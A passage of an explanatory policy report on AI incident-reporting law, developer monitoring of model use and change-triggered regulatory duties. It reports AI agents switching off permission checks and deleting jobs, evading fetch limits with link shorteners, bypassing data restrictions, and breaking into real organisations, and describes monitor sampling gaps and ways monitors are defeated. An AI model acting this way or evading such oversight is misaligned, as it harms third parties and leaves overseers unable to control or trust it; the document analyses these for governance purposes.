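In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to systems classed as high-risk, so they will have little practical effect before those dates.

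The delay did not affect Article 55. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025 and that enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, 3% is far more than California's $1 million per violation.

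Companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the Code, but those that have not signed are still bound by Article 55. According to the European Parliament's researchers, only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and by October the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) therefore wrongly says that signatories are presumed to comply.

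### New York's final version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. The legislature rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* confirms that the final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. In an earlier version, the threshold for an incident was much higher, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

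New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to Foxxelabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. Governor Kathy Hochul announced that period when she signed the bill in December 2025. Developers will have about a fifth of the time that California allows to report the same rare events. Reports will be exempt from public disclosure, as in California. From January 1, 2028, the state office that receives them must publish anonymised totals each year and may recommend changes to the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

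### Three invented events

Suppose a large developer has a model above both computing thresholds and has signed the European Code. None of the events below involves a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| Event | California now, New York from 2027 | EU Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak used in a failed attack | No report | Probably no report |
| An agent deletes a customer's data | No report | Within 15 days, if the harm to property is serious |
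| A gradual rise in harmful advice | No report | No report until it leads to a death (10 days) or serious harm to health (15 days) |

In the first case, a user writes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safety rules, and obtains malware to use against a water company. The company's defences block the attack, and the developer discovers the conversation a week later. Because no harm has occurred, only the deception category of California's definition could apply, and it doesn't cover this case because the model deceived nobody. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, even if the user is obviously preparing another attempt, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. In Europe, a blocked attack is probably not a serious cybersecurity breach, though the five-day deadline might apply if the malware had got into the company's network. Either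 way, the developer would have to consider the jailbreak in its monitoring under Measure 3.5, since cyberattacks are one of the Code's listed systemic risks.

In the second case, an AI agent that is tidying a retailer's files deletes its order database, and the retailer loses $2 million. SB 53 counts intangible property, so lost data can be damage, but the loss is far below the $1 billion catastrophic threshold. Losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. If the agent hid the deletion from the retailer, that would not be reportable either, because the deception category covers only deception of the developer. The developer may have to report the loss under the European definition, which includes serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't specify how large a loss is serious. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and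 the retailer may never tell it. The firmest deadline comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is not specific to AI. If the database held personal data covered by the GDPR, the retailer would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

The third event is closest to the failing diagnostic tool described earlier. People have 2 million conversations a month with the model about their medicines. Over six months, the share in which it gives dangerous advice rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, or from 200 conversations a month to 800. The developer notices the rise in a sample but knows of nobody who has been hurt. California's report requires the date of an incident, but this rise has no date and fits none of the four categories.

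European law does not clearly require the developer to look for this problem either. The Code's four listed systemic risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bad medical advice fits none of them well, although the Code also recognises risks to public health more generally. If the advice contributed to a death, the developer would have to report the death within 10 days and include the pattern it had found. The EU requires trend reporting from medical device manufacturers, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for these models.

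Counting individual events would be a poor way to measure such a problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarised large numbers of conversations.

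### How recorded incidents compare with the duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often legal and voluntary safeguards were visible when AI systems failed. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They then looked for evidence of compliance with the AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's voluntary risk framework, using automated keyword searches and details such as who had detected the problem.

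Mumtaz and colleagues judged that the GDPR applied to 219 of the 480 incidents (46%). The study does not report an overall share of incidents that triggered a legal duty, and this is the closest figure. For 92% of those 219 incidents, there was too little public information to show whether anyone had complied. They found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 in 77.1% of all 480 incidents, and no evidence of an Article 73 report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered that article relevant.

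These percentages do not measure how often companies broke the law, because Articles 72 and 73 did not bind the providers of high-risk systems during the period and many incidents happened outside the EU. A company may also monitor a product without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the limits of public records and have not yet checked their automated coding against experts' judgments. The study did not test Article 55 or SB 53, and it excluded deliberate misuse, which includes many of the events that worry the drafters of frontier laws.

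Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations had detected themselves as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, against 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders had detected. They warn that this may be because well-run organisations are more likely to monitor. A more basic problem is that the coding for Article 72 used the method of detection as evidence of monitoring, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as compliant from the start. The gap is therefore weak evidence that monitoring improves anything else. The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is more useful, though a database built from news reports will miss problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

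### Should the trigger be narrow or broad?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect information of little use. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he recommended focusing on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities, and warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. The Office of Emergency Services defended California's threshold similarly, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. A trigger based on harm also leaves less to interpretation, because it is easier to agree on whether someone has died than on whether a faked log increases catastrophic risk.

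The main argument for a broader reporting trigger is that a developer may know about a danger without ever learning whether it led to harm. For example, it may know that a model has given someone substantial help with a biological weapon, or that the model's weights are missing. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes reporting before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. Stolen weights can meet all three conditions, since nobody can recall a copy. In that case, a report made only after someone is injured would lose most of its benefit.

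*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The law's trigger serves that purpose badly. If the law did not cover any of the break-ins that became public in the summer of 2026, the state's first annual summary may contain very little.

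Thierer's objection is strong against a duty to report every malfunction, but weak against a duty to report a short list of serious events, such as stolen weights and escapes from test environments. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and a California state office can read that many reports.

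Support for a wider duty has grown since the summer. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wants the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", and the governor's November recommendations include more incident reporting. In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has introduced a bill that would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. These proposals still focus on incidents, so they would probably not cover the rise from 200 dangerous answers a month to 800 unless developers also had to report rates at regular intervals.

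## How do developers monitor the use of their models, and what do they find?

Under most of these laws a developer reports what it discovers, so its reports can be no better than its monitoring. In usage monitoring, automated tools or people inspect how a developer's deployed models are used and how they behave. A person may misuse a model that works as designed, for example to write malware. The model may also misbehave during a legitimate task, for example by deleting files it should have left alone, and a method that catches misuse can miss this completely.

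### From a classifier to the police

The first check on a conversation is automated. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, scores the user's message and then the answer. If a score is high enough, the service can refuse the request or cut the answer off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company uses classifiers on both the inputs and outputs of its generally released models.

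These checks have to be fast, which limits how thorough they can be. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes slower layers behind them. Flagged exchanges go to slower, more thorough classifiers, and other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast checks miss. When analyzing everything would cost too much, the developer analyzes a sample.

Investigators then look at the whole account, because a harmful project can consist of requests that each look innocent. Anthropic has seen attackers take over a customer's account or access key and use the model against that customer. It caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's summary of the company's report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen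 key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

Human reviewers decide what to do about the accounts that remain. They can dismiss the alarm, ban the user or refer the case to the authorities. A company can ban a user once it concludes that they broke its rules. Companies set a higher threshold for referrals, because a referral means giving a private conversation to the police.

### Why most alarms are false

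Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, far below the 10% false alarm rate in the earlier example of a diagnostic test. In 10 million conversations, the classifier would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
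| Missed or correctly left alone | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are correct, or 1 in 106. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 840 hours, and most of that time would go to reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

If a second, slower check keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 586 conversations, of which 86, or roughly 1 in 7, are harmful. Reading them takes 49 hours. But the system now misses 14 harmful conversations instead of 5.

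Counting flags by account can help too. If errors are random, someone who has 100 harmless conversations in a month has less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of collecting three false flags. Someone who has five harmful conversations will almost certainly collect three correct ones. In practice, errors aren't random. A crime novelist or a security engineer may set off the same classifier every day, and a second classifier may wrongly flag the same words. Somebody still has to read the conversations and judge the user's intent.

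### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection identified a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the account's owner killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school before dying by suicide, the German broadcaster DW reported.

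OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged the account to human reviewers, who considered banning it and referring it to the police. They did not see "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time for a police referral. The system and the reviewers had therefore identified a dangerous person eight months early, but the referral rule kept the warning from reaching anyone who could have investigated it.

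OpenAI had already begun to change that rule with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Its criteria now cover users who pose an imminent risk but never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if discovered today. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

The attacker also returned to ChatGPT after the ban, using a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company learned of this account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system and review its detection thresholds periodically.

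Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people it will report to the police under the new criteria for each attack it might prevent, even if a lower threshold looks obviously right in hindsight. The letter does not give the number of accounts that reach the same stage of review, or the number whose owners turn out to be harmless.

### How Clio studies groups of conversations

Classifiers flag only the kinds of use they were trained to detect. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to discover how else people were using its models, without employees reading their conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024).

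In Clio, a Claude model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Clio then converts the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups nearby ones into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and description, again without private details, and arranges the clusters into broader categories. Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and another automated check looks for any remaining private information. Analysts see the remaining clusters, such as requests for help with a particular kind of programming, but not the conversations in them.

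To test the method, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They then applied it to a million real conversations. Clio also revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and the company removed the network. Banning accounts requires identifying the individual accounts in a group, so enforcement needs an exception to the rule that people see only groups.

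Clio was also useful for checking the classifiers. Some had been flagging job applicants who wanted help with their own CVs, apparently because a CV contains a lot of personal information.

The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare behaviour. At the rate in the worked example, a million conversations would contain 10 harmful ones. If the minimum were 50, those 10 could not form their own group, and an analyst would find them only if they were part of a larger suspicious cluster. Clio is therefore better at finding widespread changes than at finding a lone attacker, such as the one in Tumbler Ridge.

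### Monitoring the model itself

Monitoring methods differ in whether they can reveal misuse by users or faults in the model's answers. A misuse classifier may not flag a bad answer, because the user may have broken no rule. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, which was a fault in its answers regardless of what users asked.

| Method | A person misusing the model | The model misbehaving |
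|---|---|---|
| Classifier on inputs | Openly harmful requests | Nothing, since the model has not yet acted |
| Classifier on outputs | Harmful answers | Harmful text, but rarely a plausible lie |
| Patterns in an account | Split-up tasks, repeated attempts | Little, unless the same fault recurs there |
| Grouped summaries | Coordinated use by many accounts | A common fault, if the summaries record how the model behaved |
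| Records of an agent's actions | Attacks carried out with tools | Unauthorised commands, deletions, false accounts of its work |

The records in the last row matter most for monitoring misbehaviour, and developers can inspect them most fully inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when the company uses them internally. It distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines an agent's work afterwards, from blocking measures, which can stop an action before it happens.

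For the asynchronous part, two Claude models read the traffic. The blog's summary gives the share that they check.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent software, with extended reasoning | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
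| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Another automated stage removes false alarms, leaving about 50 cases a week for human researchers. The share of traffic checked varies widely. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that contributed to a worse risk rating that summer all occurred in traffic of which 0.2% was checked. If the monitor picked each of an agent's requests independently at that rate, it would have an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an incident of 100 requests, and an 86% chance for an incident of 1,000. It would still have to detect from that request that something was wrong.

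Anthropic's monitoring did not cover some internal agents. In one case, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks.

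Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write out as they work. In tests reported in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's monitoring of its evaluations performed poorly during the break-ins that the company disclosed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began a retrospective review after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The review found break-ins at three organisations.

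In each case, an outside partner had built the test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have been online. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

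Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is a rare case of a developer publishing both a count and the number of records behind it. The result is fairly reassuring about how often such events had happened, but less so about how long they stayed hidden. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that an April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and said there was no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident, discovered later, had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The records already existed, but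 nobody had searched them for this problem until another company announced one.

Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported smaller failures. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the effects minimal.

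### What METR concluded about the monitoring

METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low", mainly because models acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a test by the UK institute. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

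Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

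After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The blog's summary gives some idea of why. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors do not cover all agents and that there are simple ways to disable them, but it omits the specifics to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives outsiders a more flattering picture of the monitoring.

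Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. The reviewers' judgment of the monitoring fits with an earlier test, in which a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. The employee found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company had fixed by August.

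### Counts with and without a denominator

Developers' best-known publications on misuse are threat reports, which describe the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they have caught. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any that was detected until it no longer was.

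The cases Anthropic describes are useful to defenders, who can look for the same methods. They cannot show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. A longer list from one year to the next also does not prove that misuse has grown, since the company may have hired more investigators.

OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 also can't be used to calculate how common misuse is. The company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, while ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, but a network may be one person or hundreds, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The report did estimate that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Google's threat reports likewise describe groups and techniques, and all three companies' reports mainly cover notable cases.

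Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* came much closer to reporting a rate. It estimated the share of users and messages that showed signs of serious mental distress. The last column applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
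| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The suicide figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the two percentages measure slightly different things.

However, OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably because such conversations are so rare. The classifier in the worked example, with its false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would flag 1 message in 1,000 even if no user were suicidal, which is twice the share that OpenAI reported. A developer has to measure its classifier's errors and correct for them before such an estimate is meaningful.

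The percentages describe the people who write to ChatGPT and do not show that it harmed them, because many people in distress would have looked for someone to talk to anyway. To judge the model, OpenAI had clinicians grade its answers and estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% in several areas of mental health. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for a good answer was uncertain. Still, repeating both measurements with the same method every few months would show whether distress or bad answers were becoming more common, which a single estimate cannot do.

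A low count can also mean that the monitor was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rate the answers of Anthropic's models used the models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors were involved. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the log showed nothing wrong for eleven months. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, it flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

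### Where developers cannot look

The monitoring described so far works only when conversations pass through the developer's servers. When a company releases a model's weights for download, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs. In November 2025 Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware requested its commands from a downloadable Chinese model hosted on Hugging Face, so the model's developer could not have caught this use through monitoring.

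Some business customers have contracts that prevent the developer from keeping their data. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot compare it with earlier requests or search old transcripts for a newly discovered problem, as Anthropic did with 481 million transcripts. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can make such comparisons. Hospitals, banks and others with strict privacy duties have good reasons to object.

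Customers can also buy access to a model through a cloud company, which may hold the logs instead of the developer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the signs of an incident can be spread among cloud providers, the model's developer and the firms that build products on it, so that none of them sees enough to recognize it. Encryption can prevent monitoring of messages altogether if a service is designed so that even its operator cannot read them.

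Developers can only partly monitor agents that run at customers' companies. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a retailer's order database, the developer's log may contain the command, but it won't show whether the retailer had a backup or wanted the database deleted. The retailer knows both but may have no record of the model's reasoning.

Developers still need reports from people even where automated monitoring is good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study by Yan and colleagues of cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered faults in running services, which engineers are well equipped to measure. Harm that affects many users slightly, or appears only after they have closed the chat, is probably harder for a developer to detect without their reports.

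## Which changes to a system or its surroundings create new duties?

Most of the duties described so far apply all the time or begin with an incident. Others begin when something changes, and require the maker to test again, publish something or wait for approval. The maker can alter the system, for example by retraining its model, or offer the same system in new places or to new people. The system's surroundings can also change without the maker doing anything, as when a hospital's patients get older. Regulators in all three fields have rules about changes that makers choose, but very few about changes in the surroundings.

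### Getting a device's changes approved in advance

For most AI medical devices in the United States, the manufacturer must file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. Retraining a classifier can easily count as the first kind of change. A company that wanted to retrain every few months would have to file repeated submissions or continue selling an outdated model.

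Since the end of 2022, American law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the changes, an assessment of their benefits and risks, and a protocol for making them that covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates.

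Suppose a program looks for pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows the company to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The company may release the new version only if, on fresh images from five hospitals, it catches at least 90% of cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy patients. The company could immediately release a version that catches 91% and wrongly flags 8%, but not one that catches 93% and wrongly flags 14%, even though the latter finds more pneumonia. The company would need a new submission for the program to read children's X-rays or look for tuberculosis, because a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reported this requirement in an earlier draft of the guidance.

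The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published similar principles in August 2026 in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Under these principles, the pass marks should be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the plan should include a mechanism to block any update that misses them. Revising the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation. A plan may also let the manufacturer tune the software separately for each hospital or patient. This could help with local differences, but it makes monitoring harder, because ten hospitals may be running ten different models and a pooled error rate could hide one that is failing.

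The plan requires much less monitoring after release than testing before release. IMDRF writes that a plan "may include" postmarket surveillance and real-world monitoring. The American statute lets the FDA require notification when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but it does not require every plan to measure accuracy in use. A plan also doesn't oblige the company to update anything. The manufacturer in the example could have permission to retrain for new scanners but never learn that hospitals had bought them.

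Plans are also poorly suited to urgent repairs. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that are generally unsuitable for a plan, including new patient populations and changes that address safety issues or recalls. The list apparently summarises a 2024 draft that covers all kinds of device. IMDRF seems more permissive about patients, since it would allow retraining to expand the "subset of an existing patient population". The two positions are compatible if the subset was already within the authorised use. For example, if software was authorised for all adults but trained on few people over 80, a plan could cover improving its performance for that group but not extending its use to children.

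### Europe's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, though its main rules for them now start in December 2027 at the earliest. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

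Both systems therefore give companies a reason to plan changes in advance, but they differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews an American manufacturer's plan. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, assess their own compliance, so they also judge their own list of planned changes. Higher-risk medical devices get an outside check in Europe too, because the Medical Device Regulation generally requires the notified body that certified a device to approve changes that could affect its safety, performance or prescribed conditions of use.

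The AI Act also covers changes made by customers. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for it. So does an employer that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, even if the software is unchanged. The employer must have decided on the new purpose, so a gradual change in the applicants the system assesses would not count.

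### California's permits follow the road, not the software

Under California DMV's testing rules, a company testing driverless cars must apply for a permit modification before making any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed, new days or hours, the removal or modification of a restriction, or a new vehicle model. The fee is $70, but the company must first have driven 25,000 autonomous miles with a test driver across the operational design domain, which would take ten cars 25 days at 100 miles a day each. The threshold for heavy trucks is 250,000 miles, most of which can be driven outside California.

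The application must include the past year's system failures, hard braking and federal crash reports. California DMV's deployment rules have almost the same list for commercial services and set a fee of $3,275. The company may not deploy the changes until the department approves them. Inside Global Tech calls the modification requirement "substantial".

New driving software is not on either list, so a company could replace the program that recognises pedestrians without applying, although it would have to apply to start running on Sundays. The department can immediately suspend a commercial permit if the cars have autonomous functions that the company did not disclose, but a new version of a disclosed function may not count as an undisclosed one.

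The safety case could have filled this gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the conditions it will drive in. In its reasons for the rules, the California DMV calls it a document that manufacturers "must refine throughout the lifecycle" of the driving system. The department had proposed that companies testing driverless cars submit a modified safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be burdensome. Companies now describe the safety case when they apply for a permit or a modification, when they renew a testing permit every two years, or when the department asks. Commercial permits don't expire, so a robotaxi company that stayed within its existing limits could update its software for years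 without sending a new description unless the department asked for one.

California has one duty that begins with a change in a car's surroundings. Companies running a commercial service must certify that they will update their cars by the date a new traffic law takes effect, and that they have a process for keeping maps consistent with changes to the roads. If customers own the cars, the California DMV forbids the manufacturer to let the automated system operate on public roads until the available updates are installed. These requirements work because laws have effective dates and road works leave visible traces, unlike a gradual change in how pedestrians behave, which has no set date and leaves no such trace.

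### When an over-the-air fix is a recall

Federal law deals with software more directly, but only once there is a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds such a defect in its vehicles must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and fix the fault for free. This process is a recall, whether a garage makes the repair or the company sends new software. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that improved the detection of emergency lights. Waymo has since filed several recalls that it carried out through software.

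An update is therefore part of a recall if it corrects behaviour that posed an unreasonable risk to safety, however little code it changes. A complete rewrite that makes a safe car brake more smoothly is not part of a recall. The manufacturer normally decides first whether the risk is unreasonable, although NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

In California, a company in commercial service must send the state a copy of its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA. While a recall of the automated driving system remains open, the state may immediately suspend the affected vehicles. This power is sensible if the cars are still dangerous, but it also gives a company a reason to call a repair an improvement, particularly if it cannot update every car at once.

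### Frontier developers write their own trigger

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to AGORA's copy of the Act, every report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer does not need state approval for the report or the release.

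The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but not a framework, so outsiders may never see their criteria.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which came out before the law, made the model noticeably more flattering to users but probably didn't change its ability to help with a weapon. A developer whose criteria concerned catastrophic risk could reasonably decide that such an update needed no report.

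Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a safeguard in its framework without telling the public for up to a month.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents and near misses. If signatories deliberately make a change to the model that would materially undermine the explanation, they must finish the new assessment before releasing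 the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its circumstances have not changed.

The table compares the main duties to seek approval, repeat an assessment or update documents. It leaves out recalls and incident reports.

| Regime | The maker alters the system | The maker extends its use | The world changes |
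|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, most AI devices | New submission if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless a plan covers it | New submission for a major change in intended use | No duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | New assessment for an unplanned change of purpose | No duty |
| California, driverless cars | Application for a new vehicle model or automation level, but not for software alone | Application for new areas, road types or hours, higher speeds or fewer restrictions | Updates for new traffic laws and changed roads, in commercial service |
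| SB 53 | Public report if the developer considers the change substantial | No duty | No duty |
| EU Code of Practice | New risk assessment if the change undermines the old one | New risk assessment if the new use undermines the old one | New risk assessment if the change undermines the old one |

### The same product, with older users

Suppose that many people over 80 start using three products, although the makers have changed nothing and have not advertised to them. Doctors use a diagnostic tool on these patients. The FDA authorised the tool for all adults, but the manufacturer tested it mostly on people under 70. Robotaxis stop for longer because the new passengers get in slowly. A chatbot receives many more questions about combining medicines.

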